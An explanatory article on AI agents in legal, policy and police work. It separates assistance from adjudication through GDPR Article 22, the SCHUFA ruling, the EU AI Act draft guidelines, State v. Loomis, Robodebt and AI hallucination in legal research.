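# AI agents in legal, policy and police work: assistance without the power to decide cases

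## What the agents do and what it means to decide a case

Courts, government departments and police forces use AI systems to search the law, summarise files, draft rulings, regulations and reports, and suggest lines of inquiry. Usually, a human official still makes every decision about a person's rights, duties or liberty. The system supplies *decision support*, which is output that the official may use, change or ignore. An *automated decision* is one made about a person without *meaningful human involvement*. Such involvement means review by someone with the power, knowledge, information and time to reach a different result. A signature alone does not show that this review took place, because an official can sign a draft without reading it.

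### From language model to agent

A *language model* is a program trained on text that produces text in reply to a request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through a network of adjustable numerical weights, and each time the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm shifts the weights to improve the next prediction. In post-training, they refine the result with selected examples and with rewards for outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can check. This training does not give the model a register of statutes and cases to consult. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that a public chatbot returns the most likely combination of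 words, which is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases or email. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffolding, keeps it running through a repeated cycle. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides this cycle into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An agent asked for an address's history might query the crime database, find that the street was renumbered in 2019, query again under the old number, and save a summary to the case file. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, requires at a minimum that a system do most of a task independently, while still relying on its user for critical determinations. In practice, the system must be able to choose tools and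 must have "write access", which lets it change things on a computer as well as read them.

Many tools in courts and police stations are simpler than agents, such as transcribers and programs that draft one document on request, but the same questions about who decides apply to them. Agents differ because they also act. Ankita Upadhyay of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, says in Butler (2026), *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*: "generative AI gives you an answer. Agentic AI takes an action". A person can catch mistakes in a draft before it is used, but an agent may send an email before anyone has checked it.

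A system's autonomy, meaning how long it runs without anyone's approval, is separate from its legal authority. Court officials in Palm Beach County, Florida, use an agent that identifies and classifies each incoming filing, extracts the data and routes the filing onward. By Butler's account, the agent runs 20 hours a day and has handled up to 5 million documents. It is highly autonomous but has no power to rule on anything. A chatbot that answers a single question from a judge about whether to grant bail has almost no autonomy, but its answer could still lead the judge to jail someone.

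### Why fluent text can be false

*Fabrication* is model output with no basis in the model's sources, such as an invented case. Most writers call it hallucination, and some also use that word for any false output.

The fullest account of the cause comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and it has two parts. One is statistical. Some facts follow a pattern that a model can learn (spelling, say) and others, such as birthdays, follow none. The paper compares producing true statements with an easier job, sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and false ones, and proves that

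err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is its error rate at the sorting job, |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must also produce false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A case citation is much more like a birthday than a spelling rule, because the volume and page can't be worked out from the parties' names.

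The other part is grading, because most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests teach them to guess. Kalai and colleagues also apply this analysis to models connected to search, so a link to a legal database does not by itself remove the problem.

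*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews the competing explanations for hallucinations and cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them across all inputs. It also cites evidence that larger models give usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions. The proof does not show how often hallucinations occur in ordinary work, and the press release for the international safety report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), lists them among the failures that have become less common. But a reviewer who finds one false citation in five hundred probably checks less carefully than one who finds one in five. This is called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss what it fails to flag.

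### One burglary, from the call to the sentence

Suppose a woman in England comes home to find her back door forced and her jewellery box missing, and calls the police. Eleven days later they arrest a man, and the following year a court sentences him for the burglary.

| Stage | What an agent could do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The call | Transcribe and translate it, search for earlier incidents at the address, recommend a priority | Police staff decide whether and how fast to send someone |
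| First visit | Draft the report from body-camera audio | The officer answers for the report, the witness for her own statement |
| Investigation | Search camera footage, list similar burglaries, suggest a name | Officers choose which leads to follow; a magistrate grants or refuses a search warrant |
| Arrest | Summarise the grounds for suspicion | A constable needs reasonable grounds to suspect the man and to think the arrest necessary; a custody officer rules on detention |
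| Charge | Assemble the file, list what is missing, draft a case summary | A police officer or a Crown prosecutor, depending on the case |
| Bail and trial | Transcribe hearings, index the evidence, build a chronology | The court decides on bail; magistrates, or normally a jury in the Crown Court, decide guilt |
| Sentence | Search guidelines and earlier cases, draft routine passages | The judge or magistrates |

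Vendors already sell tools for the tasks in the table's first rows. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the city council of Rialto, California, approved a nine-year, $14.3 million package with AI-written reports, live translation of more than 50 languages, AI search of surveillance cameras, and drones. Rick Smith, who runs Axon, which sells such packages, told investors that at least half of a police department's workload is automatable. The sergeant who heads the deputies' union in Pima County, Arizona, called that absurd. Smith's estimate concerns workload, the table's middle column. Police leaders in Kennewick, Washington, bought the tools but left them switched off while they decided, among other things, whether to use AI-written reports for arrests or only for cases like reported thefts.

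In charging, the work an agent can do is closely tied to the decision itself. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Director's Guidance on Charging*, which the Director of Public Prosecutions issues under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, divides charging decisions between police and prosecutors and has annexes on the material and information required. *Condensed charging guidance published to improve police case file quality* (Jacques, 2025) reports that the full guidance ran to 66 pages before police and prosecutors produced an eight-page version. Checking a file against a long list suits an agent, but deciding whether to charge is a different task. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's code, prosecutors should quickly stop a case if it fails the evidential test and further investigation cannot strengthen it, or if the public interest clearly does not require a prosecution. The suspect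 may also submit evidence, which an agent that summarises only the police file will leave out.

The rules are stricter in court. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that they must always read the underlying documents and that they are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) goes further for cases about liberty. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) call for full human judicial intervention in these cases and limit generative AI to technical support. On that reading, an agent could probably fetch the sentencing guideline for burglary, but it could not propose a 26-month sentence.

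### Adjudication and other public power

*Adjudication* is deciding, with legal effect, how the law applies to a particular person or dispute, and *adjudicative authority* is the legal power to do so. Examples of adjudication include issuing a search warrant, ruling on bail, reaching a verdict and imposing a sentence.

Government agencies decide cases too. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the US statute on federal agencies published by the National Archives, excludes courts from its definition of "agency" and defines adjudication as an agency's process for making an "order". An order is a final disposition in any matter other than rule making, including licensing. An official who refuses someone a licence is therefore adjudicating, even if the refusal is a two-line letter.

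Making rules is a different power. The same statute defines a rule as an agency statement with "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. Suppose that, after a run of burglaries, a ministry proposes a regulation requiring second-hand jewellers to record every seller's identity, and invites public comments. An agent could transcribe the public meetings, sort four thousand responses by argument, search for conflicts with existing law, draft the clauses and recommend an option. The minister, or in the American case the head of the agency, decides what the rule will be and signs it. Signing it does not decide anyone's case; adjudication begins only when an official refuses a licence to a particular jeweller for breaking the rule. A skewed summary of the responses would do harm earlier and more widely than an error in one case, because it would shape the rule for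 every jeweller in the country.

Investigators gather facts. Police arrest people and prosecutors charge them on suspicion, and a court may later reject the accusation. Investigators, police and prosecutors don't adjudicate, because they don't determine whether a suspect committed the crime. But their actions can still lead to a suspect losing his liberty. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, notes that people in pretrial detention make up about a third of the world's prisoners (Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*).

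An error early in the burglary case shows how this happens. A face-recognition search on doorbell footage returns the wrong man. An officer puts his photograph in an array with several others, and a neighbour picks him out. Satterthwaite describes this pattern, in which the prosecution relies on the neighbour's identification at trial and the software search never enters the court record, so the defence cannot challenge it. People made every decision and the software had no authority to decide the case, yet the man may have spent months in a cell. Clerical work carries a milder risk. A system that puts a new case in the wrong category can delay it, and the person waiting may have no way to appeal against the routing decision.

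### Why the law reserves decisions for people

The simplest reason agents do not decide cases is that they lack the legal authority. Constitutions and statutes give judicial power to judges. CEPEJ concludes that judges may not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to a generative system, and that its output can never bind them. This applies however good the system's draft is, just as an excellent judgment issued by someone who holds no judicial office has no legal force.

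Accountability also needs an identifiable person. A party can appeal against a judge's ruling, and a superior can discipline an officer. In Butler's report, Upadhyay warns of "accountability diffusion", in which a document comes out of a long chain of automated steps and nobody can easily tell where human judgement ended.

Reasons matter too, because people can only contest a decision if they know the real grounds for it. Satterthwaite reports UNESCO's concern that judges who are given an AI recommendation may start writing to justify departing from it instead of explaining why they decided as they did. CEPEJ's remedy is that judges should not have to justify departing from a recommendation.

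Whether the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires a human judge is contested. Satterthwaite interprets it as requiring access to one, a view widely shared among the judges she consulted. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human being") argues that the fair-trial clauses of the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights implicitly require a human judge, and that this requirement should be made explicit.

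Some of the judges also told Satterthwaite that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasoned decisions. This seems to be the weakest argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that work through explicit intermediate steps and that reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Legal judgement is different from olympiad mathematics, but any new model could undermine an argument based on what AI cannot do. The arguments from authority and accountability do not depend on AI's limits. Neither does CEPEJ's argument about constitutional review, which is that the task would belong to people even if AI became capable of it, because it concerns how citizens have chosen to govern themselves.

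### The case for assistance

Slow justice also does harm, most of all to people in custody. Satterthwaite, who is not enthusiastic about the technology, cites a count of more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment in Brazil and reports that many people there think greater speed is worth the risks of an AI tool. In Nigeria, the organisation Citizens' Gavel is trying to help prosecutors scan a paper file and get a quick legal opinion on whether a detainee could be released before trial. It hopes to cut the time from arrest to release from months to days. This is still only an aim, but the slow human process is hardly the cautious choice for a detainee who should not be in prison.

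The argument from cost is similar. Machine translation is cheaper than an interpreter, but much less reliable in languages with little text online. In one field study, 90% of legal aid professionals with free access to research and drafting tools reported higher productivity. This figure is self-reported, and checking the tools' work reduces the gain. As Satterthwaite points out, a judge who must repeat a tool's work by hand to verify it saves no time.

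Using AI to make court decisions more consistent has both benefits and risks. CEPEJ suggests using it to find claims that raise the same legal question, so that courts can resolve them uniformly. According to Satterthwaite, courts in China use tools that monitor and evaluate judges' decisions and reward conformity with the model's output. Similar cases should be treated alike, but judges must remain free to find that a case is different.

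All of these benefits depend on a person really making the decision, and Satterthwaite doubts that a "human in the loop" is always enough. A summary that plays down one piece of evidence may lead a judge to disregard that evidence. For this reason, the EU AI Act lists systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law as *high-risk*, which means they must meet duties on testing, records and oversight.

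An organisation can test whether the person really decides. It can place a *seeded error*, a known mistake such as a wrong time in the burglary chronology, in a draft to see whether the reviewer finds it. The supervisor then corrects the error before anyone relies on the draft. It can run a *shadow trial*, in which the system works on real cases but no decision-maker sees its output. It can also keep an *audit trail*, a stored record of what the system was given, what it did and produced, and what a human changed. In the burglary case, the defence would have seen from that record that the first identification came from software.

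## Deciding whether a task is assistance or adjudication

The same risk score can be advice in one office and a decision in another. Suppose officials at one benefits office read each file, compare it with the score and often reject the score. Officials at a neighbouring office have two minutes per file and have never rejected a score, so the score determines the outcome, whoever signs the letter. EU data protection law treats the two offices differently because its rules depend on how the decision about the person is made, whereas the EU AI Act treats them alike because its rules depend on the purpose for which the provider built the software. Anyone approving a system therefore has to establish separately whether its output is in effect a decision and which duties apply to the tool.

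### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the right applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects the person. The law firm TLT lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If it relies on EU or national law, that law must include suitable safeguards.

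In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it much harder for an organisation to exploit the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of an otherwise unchanged process. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, but it kept the weightings secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting the application.

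The Court disagreed. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court noted a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Producing the score therefore counts as an automated decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to give the explanation without knowing how the score was produced, and the agency, which did know, would not have to give one.

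The ruling sets no percentage for reliance. Verfassungsblog points out that the Court took its description of the bank's behaviour from the German court that referred the case, so it never had to say how to measure reliance. Almost 100% is clearly enough, but nobody can say with confidence whether 80% would be. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it, so an authority can't run an automated system and wait for complaints.

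The case concerned a private lender, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that. If a company sells fraud scores to a benefits office and the officials nearly always follow them, the company is probably making the decisions.

When police and criminal courts process personal data to investigate or prosecute crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Its Article 11 bans decisions based solely on automated processing that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 has no exception for consent, which makes sense because a suspect in a police station is hardly free to refuse. Its wording is close enough to Article 22 of the GDPR that a court would probably apply the SCHUFA reasoning to it.

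### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their reliability or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, although ministers may do so by regulation. Until they do, an organisation needs its own test. The four elements of power, knowledge, information and time are useful because an auditor can check each one.

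Parliament also dropped the general prohibition. An organisation may now take significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records and ethnicity. Parallel rules cover the police, who may withhold these safeguards in some circumstances, for instance to avoid obstructing an inquiry. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

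If a decision counts as automated, British law mostly attaches duties to it, while EU law bans it with exceptions. Neither law authorizes a program to decide cases that a statute reserves for a magistrate or another official.

### How the EU AI Act classifies systems

The AI Act borrows its method from product safety law. Its Annex III lists eight areas of use, and a system intended for one of the specific uses within them is normally high-risk. Point 6 covers law enforcement and has five entries:

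- estimating a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- estimating the risk that a person will offend or reoffend (the Act bans some of these predictions outright)
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

Point 8 covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in out-of-court dispute resolution. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, leaves out purely ancillary administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, that do not affect justice in individual cases.

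The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the fullest account of how these entries apply. Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it cannot change what the system is for. A judge who rewrites every line of a machine's draft judgment is still using a high-risk drafting tool. Human oversight is one of the duties that a high-risk system must meet under Article 14, so it would be circular to exempt a system from those duties because a human oversees it.

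Article 6(3) provides four exceptions for systems that fall within a listed use but do not materially influence decisions. The human's role can matter for these exceptions, but only as evidence that the system's task is minor.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. It might file visa documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them, goes beyond this exception.
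- The system improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, as when it proofreads a finished judgment. If it produces a substantially different answer, it has replaced the work.
- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, after officials have finished their assessments. It may flag an odd decision for proper human review but may not propose a new outcome.
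- The system performs a preparatory task, such as indexing a file or supplying general legal references. A specific recommendation about the case is not preparatory.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. A program that checks a probation officer's risk form for mismatched dates can be exempt, but one that fills in the risk score cannot. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them.

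The provider makes this assessment itself. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and must register the system. A buyer should ask for that document, because the provider has an interest in qualifying for the exception.

In the draft, the European Commission treats linked components as one system when their joint output influences an individual decision, and it gives agentic systems as an example. A vendor therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification by selling an agent's components separately. For example, a tool for repetitive lawsuits might group claims by their facts, find earlier rulings and suggest text for the new ruling. The grouping could be exempt if it stood alone, but the tool as a whole is high-risk.

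A general-purpose chatbot's intended purpose depends on its sales materials as well as its instructions, so a line in the terms of service forbidding judicial use does not help a company that advertises the chatbot to judges. The European Commission also warns users that, under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can take on the provider's obligations, so a court that sets up an ordinary chatbot to draft its judgments may become a provider.

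### Justice and policing examples in the draft guidelines

Most of the justice examples in the European Commission's draft depend on whether the system finds material or interprets it. Point 8 covers choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case, but not searching case law by keyword. It does not cover transcribing a hearing, even though a mistake in the transcript could affect someone's rights, but it may cover selecting the key arguments from that transcript. Assigning cases by judges' workload is administrative, but deciding whether a case needs a panel of judges might not be. A program that sorts new claims into contract or inheritance cases can be exempt, but loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation.

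Drafting decisions is high-risk, and no exception applies to systems that draft small-claims decisions or orders for payment of undisputed debts. Once the judge has written a draft, a program may compare it with the case file and point out factual questions the draft leaves unaddressed, provided the program does not suggest the answers. Point 8 does not cover tools for the parties' own lawyers, because those lawyers do not act for the court.

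Some of these distinctions are unclear. The draft places case chronologies outside point 8 as long as the system organises the material without evaluating it. But if one witness puts a break-in at 21:40 and another at 22:10, a chronology that gives only one time has decided a question of fact and probably doesn't fit the draft's example. A chronology that gives both times with their sources does. The draft is also unclear about summaries. It exempts a case-law database that summarises its search results, yet elsewhere it treats identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text as interpretation. The likely distinction is between summarising published judgments in general, which is harmless, and summarising law for the case at hand, which is not. The final version should make this distinction explicit.

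In policing, the dividing line is often whether the system evaluates either a person or a piece of evidence. Testing whether camera footage is a deepfake falls under point 6, as does checking a witness's statements for consistency to judge her credibility, but sharpening a camera image does not. Calculating a detained teenager's risk of reoffending also falls under point 6, even where officials weigh the score alongside other information. Forecasting burglaries in a neighbourhood does not, if the forecast uses no individual profiles.

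The burglary agent described earlier could list break-ins that used the same method, which the draft treats as pattern detection outside point 6. If it also combined witness descriptions with personal data to suggest a name, it would be profiling potential suspects. The whole agent would then be high-risk, because linked functions count together.

The AI Act can classify a system as high-risk even if it decides nothing, as with the witness-credibility tool. A program that refuses a jeweller's licence is adjudicating, but none of the Act's law-enforcement or justice entries covers ordinary business licensing. Compliance with the AI Act therefore doesn't establish whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and a person may have a right to challenge a decision from a system that isn't labelled high-risk.

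These examples are still provisional. The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not adopted a final version. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised one by the end of the year.

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirmed on 3 December 2026. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, partly because technical standards were lacking. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, counts only one harmonised standard published so far. Systems already in use by the new date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly,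 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force buying a system today will quite possibly still be using it then.

### *State v. Loomis* and the judge's reasons

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. The best-known American ruling on algorithmic advice to judges is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's record and an interview. COMPAS rated him high on all three scales. The trial judge cited the risk assessment among his reasons for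 refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the developer kept its method secret. He also argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence but the score described groups of offenders, and that the program improperly considered his sex. The court upheld the sentence but set conditions on future use of the score. A judge may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Pre-sentence reports must warn judges about the program's limits, including its secret method and the possibility, raised in studies, that it wrongly rates minority offenders as higher risk. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that a court may consider the score but may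 not rely on it.

It is very hard to tell from a single case whether a judge has kept to this. Loomis's sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but neither he nor Loomis could test the claim. A judge can give independent reasons for a sentence and still have settled on its length after seeing the words "high risk". The SCHUFA approach can help because a pattern across hundreds of cases can reveal reliance that no individual judge would notice. But the pattern doesn't prove reliance, since an official who follows a score 95% of the time may have thought carefully about every case and agreed with the score that often.

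*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it. Its requirement that the judge give independent reasons is still worth adopting elsewhere as one of several checks.

### Robodebt and the missing official

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an organisation removes a human check but keeps the rest of the process. The welfare agency had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with the tax office's annual figures. When the two didn't match, an official investigated, if necessary by obtaining payslips from the employer, before deciding whether the person owed money. From 2016, the agency largely automated this work. It sent recipients a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy. If they did not respond or gave too little detail, the program spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

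Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the averaging could produce false debts. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Her annual income of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight, even though she truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits. The program would calculate that the agency had overpaid her.

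The agency had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new scheme started about that many investigations a week. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.7 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

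Robodebt automated decisions with serious legal effects, but its income averaging was simple arithmetic. Most definitions of AI would exclude it, and software like this would probably fall outside the AI Act. People could ask for a review, but only after the agency had claimed the debt, and they often had to find payslips several years old to disprove it. Some won, and from 2017 members of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the agency neither appealed nor stopped using it. An appeal could correct one person's result, but it didn't restore the earlier practice of having an official look for the payslips.

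### Five questions, in order

An organisation should answer five questions, based on these tests and failures, for each task an agent performs. If an agent transcribes interviews, ranks cases and drafts letters, the organisation should answer them separately for each of the three tasks.

1. Does the output settle a right or duty? Assume that everyone accepts it unchanged, and ask what is different for the person. If nothing is, the task is assistance. If a debt or refusal takes effect before any official has acted, it is an automated decision, and the organisation should go straight to the fifth question and look for a law that authorises it. The answer should include what happens by default. A file that nobody ever opens has had a result too. Where the output matters only once an official adopts it, or acts on it, continue.

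2. Can the official depart from it? Check the official's power, knowledge, information and time, and whether departing takes more paperwork than agreeing. If the official cannot realistically reach another result, treat the output as the decision.

3. How often does the official depart? A low rate can mean that the output is good or that the officials defer to it. To tell these apart, ask officials to decide a sample of cases without seeing the output. Suppose their results differ from the system's in 12% of cases when they work blind, but in only 2% when they can see its answer. The gap of ten percentage points measures the system's influence. Some of that influence may be beneficial, because the system can correct human mistakes, so an experienced colleague should examine the cases in the gap. Small samples prove little. If officials depart in none of *n* cases, the true rate could still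 be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is 10% for 30 files and 1% for 300.

4. Who forms the reasons? The official should be able to state the grounds before reading any text from the system. If the system supplies the grounds and the official merely finds them convincing, its output has done much of the deciding, even if the official chose the result.

5. Can the person contest the result before a human? That human must have the file and the power to change the outcome, and the person must know that a system was involved. A "yes" here does not turn a decision into assistance. It is a condition for running an automated decision at all. After Robodebt, the organisation should also ask who has to prove what, and whether one successful challenge leads anyone to check similar cases.

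If the answer to the second, third or fourth question is unknown, it is safer to treat the output as a decision until someone has measured its influence. The classification also needs to be repeated when circumstances change. For example, doubling each official's caseload can turn assistance into automated decision-making even if the software stays the same.

### Eight tasks

The table applies the questions to eight tasks. Its last column shows how the AI Act would probably treat each task, following the European Commission's draft where the draft has a comparable example.

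| Task | The answer that matters most | Treat it as | Likely AI Act position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case chronology with a source for every entry | It settles no right or duty | Assistance | Outside point 8 if it resolves no conflicts |
| Returning incomplete court claims | A claimant near a time limit could lose the claim | Assistance if it flags; a decision if it rejects | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task |
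| Ranking prisoners' files for release review | Staff may never reach the lowest files | A decision for the unread files | High-risk if it ranks by predicted behaviour |
| Reoffending score for a bail hearing | How often judges depart from it | A decision until the court has measured this | High-risk, with no exception |
| Reasons drafted after the judge has decided | Whether the judge supplied the grounds | Assistance if so; otherwise part of the adjudication | High-risk if it generates reasoning; exempt if it only improves style |
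| Draft order for an undisputed payment | Whether anyone reads the claim before signing | A decision if staff sign in bulk | High-risk, with no exception |
| List of similar burglaries with a suggested name | An officer needs separate grounds to arrest | Assistance, if the officer checks those grounds | List outside point 6; naming a suspect probably high-risk |
| Overpayment notice sent automatically | It demands money before any official has acted | An automated decision | High-risk if the software counts as AI |

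The ranking can determine whether anyone considers a case, even though putting files in order sounds clerical. Suppose 400 prisoners are waiting for a review and staff can read 250 files before the next batch arrives. If new files keep going in above the old ones, the prisoners at the bottom stay in custody without anyone considering their cases. The simplest remedy is to have someone read every file by a fixed date, whatever its rank. The ranking then affects only how long someone waits, which still matters.

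Most undisputed payment orders are correct, so a clerk who approves 99% of them may be doing the job properly. The departure rate is therefore little help in judging the clerk's review. It is more useful to check whether the clerk opened the claim, and what happens when the debtor did not dispute it because the letter went to an old address. A short, easy procedure for setting the order aside protects that debtor better than review by a clerk tired from reading dozens of forms.

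Drafting reasons after the decision is the most deceptive of the eight, because the remaining work looks clerical. If the judge dictates, "I reject the alibi because the till receipt puts him in town at 21:30, and I find the neighbour reliable", a system that turns this into formal prose is assisting. If the judge enters only "guilty" and asks for reasons, the system has to invent a route to the verdict, and it can nearly always find one. Judges also discover that a conclusion doesn't hold by writing out their reasons, and a fluent draft removes that chance. The draft guidelines do not include this exact example, but they classify generating the reasoning part of a judgment as high-risk. The exception for improving finished work would be hard to invoke when the reasons did not yet exist.

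### Deciding by consent

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that the parties argue on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The system analyses their submissions and summarises the claims, and the parties can check that the summary is accurate. It then drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

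This is adjudication on any reading of the five questions. The award settles who owes what, and the system drafts the reasons. Whether the human arbitrator's review is meaningful depends, as it does for a judge, on how much of the file he reads and how often he changes the result. The arrangement is still easier to defend than an AI judge, because an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. Two construction companies that want a cheaper ruling can choose this procedure, and either can refuse it, while a defendant or a benefit claimant has no comparable choice.

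Consent would not change the system's status under the AI Act. The European Commission's draft counts dispute resolution as high-risk when a system helps to interpret facts and law and the outcome binds at least one party. Arbitral awards are usually binding, while the outcome of voluntary mediation is binding only if the parties make it enforceable. In 2025, the EU added further protection for consumer disputes. The body handling the dispute must tell the parties if it uses automated means in the decision-making, and they may request a human review of the outcome. This protection matters because consumers often agree to arbitration in the small print of a contract, long before any dispute arises.

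## Researching and analysing the law

Legal research does not decide anyone's rights, so under the five questions it counts as assistance. But an official who relies on a mistake in it can wrongly refuse someone a home. According to the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a man challenged his council for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, although section 188(3) uses the word "may".

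### From a question to a memo

Suppose a council lawyer asks an agent for a two-page memo on whether the council must house someone while it reviews its refusal. The agent first has to establish which country's law and which statute apply, and what stage the case has reached. Mistakes here are easy to miss because everything that follows can be correct. While a council is still making its first decision, section 188(1) requires it to house an applicant who it has reason to believe may be homeless and in priority need. Once the applicant has asked for a review, section 188(3) lets the council choose whether to house them. An agent that overlooks the word "review" could write an accurate memo about the wrong subsection. A leading request, such as one for "cases showing that the council must house my client", does similar harm because it assumes the conclusion.

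Next, the agent searches for relevant law. In many legal products, software fetches passages from a database and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Typically, the search fails by missing a contrary authority, perhaps because the judge wrote "discretion" where the query had "duty", or because the database does not hold that court's decisions. This is probably the hardest error to notice, since nothing in the memo shows that a case is missing.

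The agent then reads the judgments and extracts a rule from each. Judges often set out both sides' arguments before accepting either, so an agent can report the losing argument as the law. It can also miss that a higher court has since overturned the decision, or the case may not support the point. The High Court gives the example of a 2025 tax appeal in which a man used AI to write his arguments. He cited genuine cases, but none was authority for what he was arguing.

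Errors in applying the law to the facts look like ordinary legal writing. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Catching such errors takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case, because no database can detect them.

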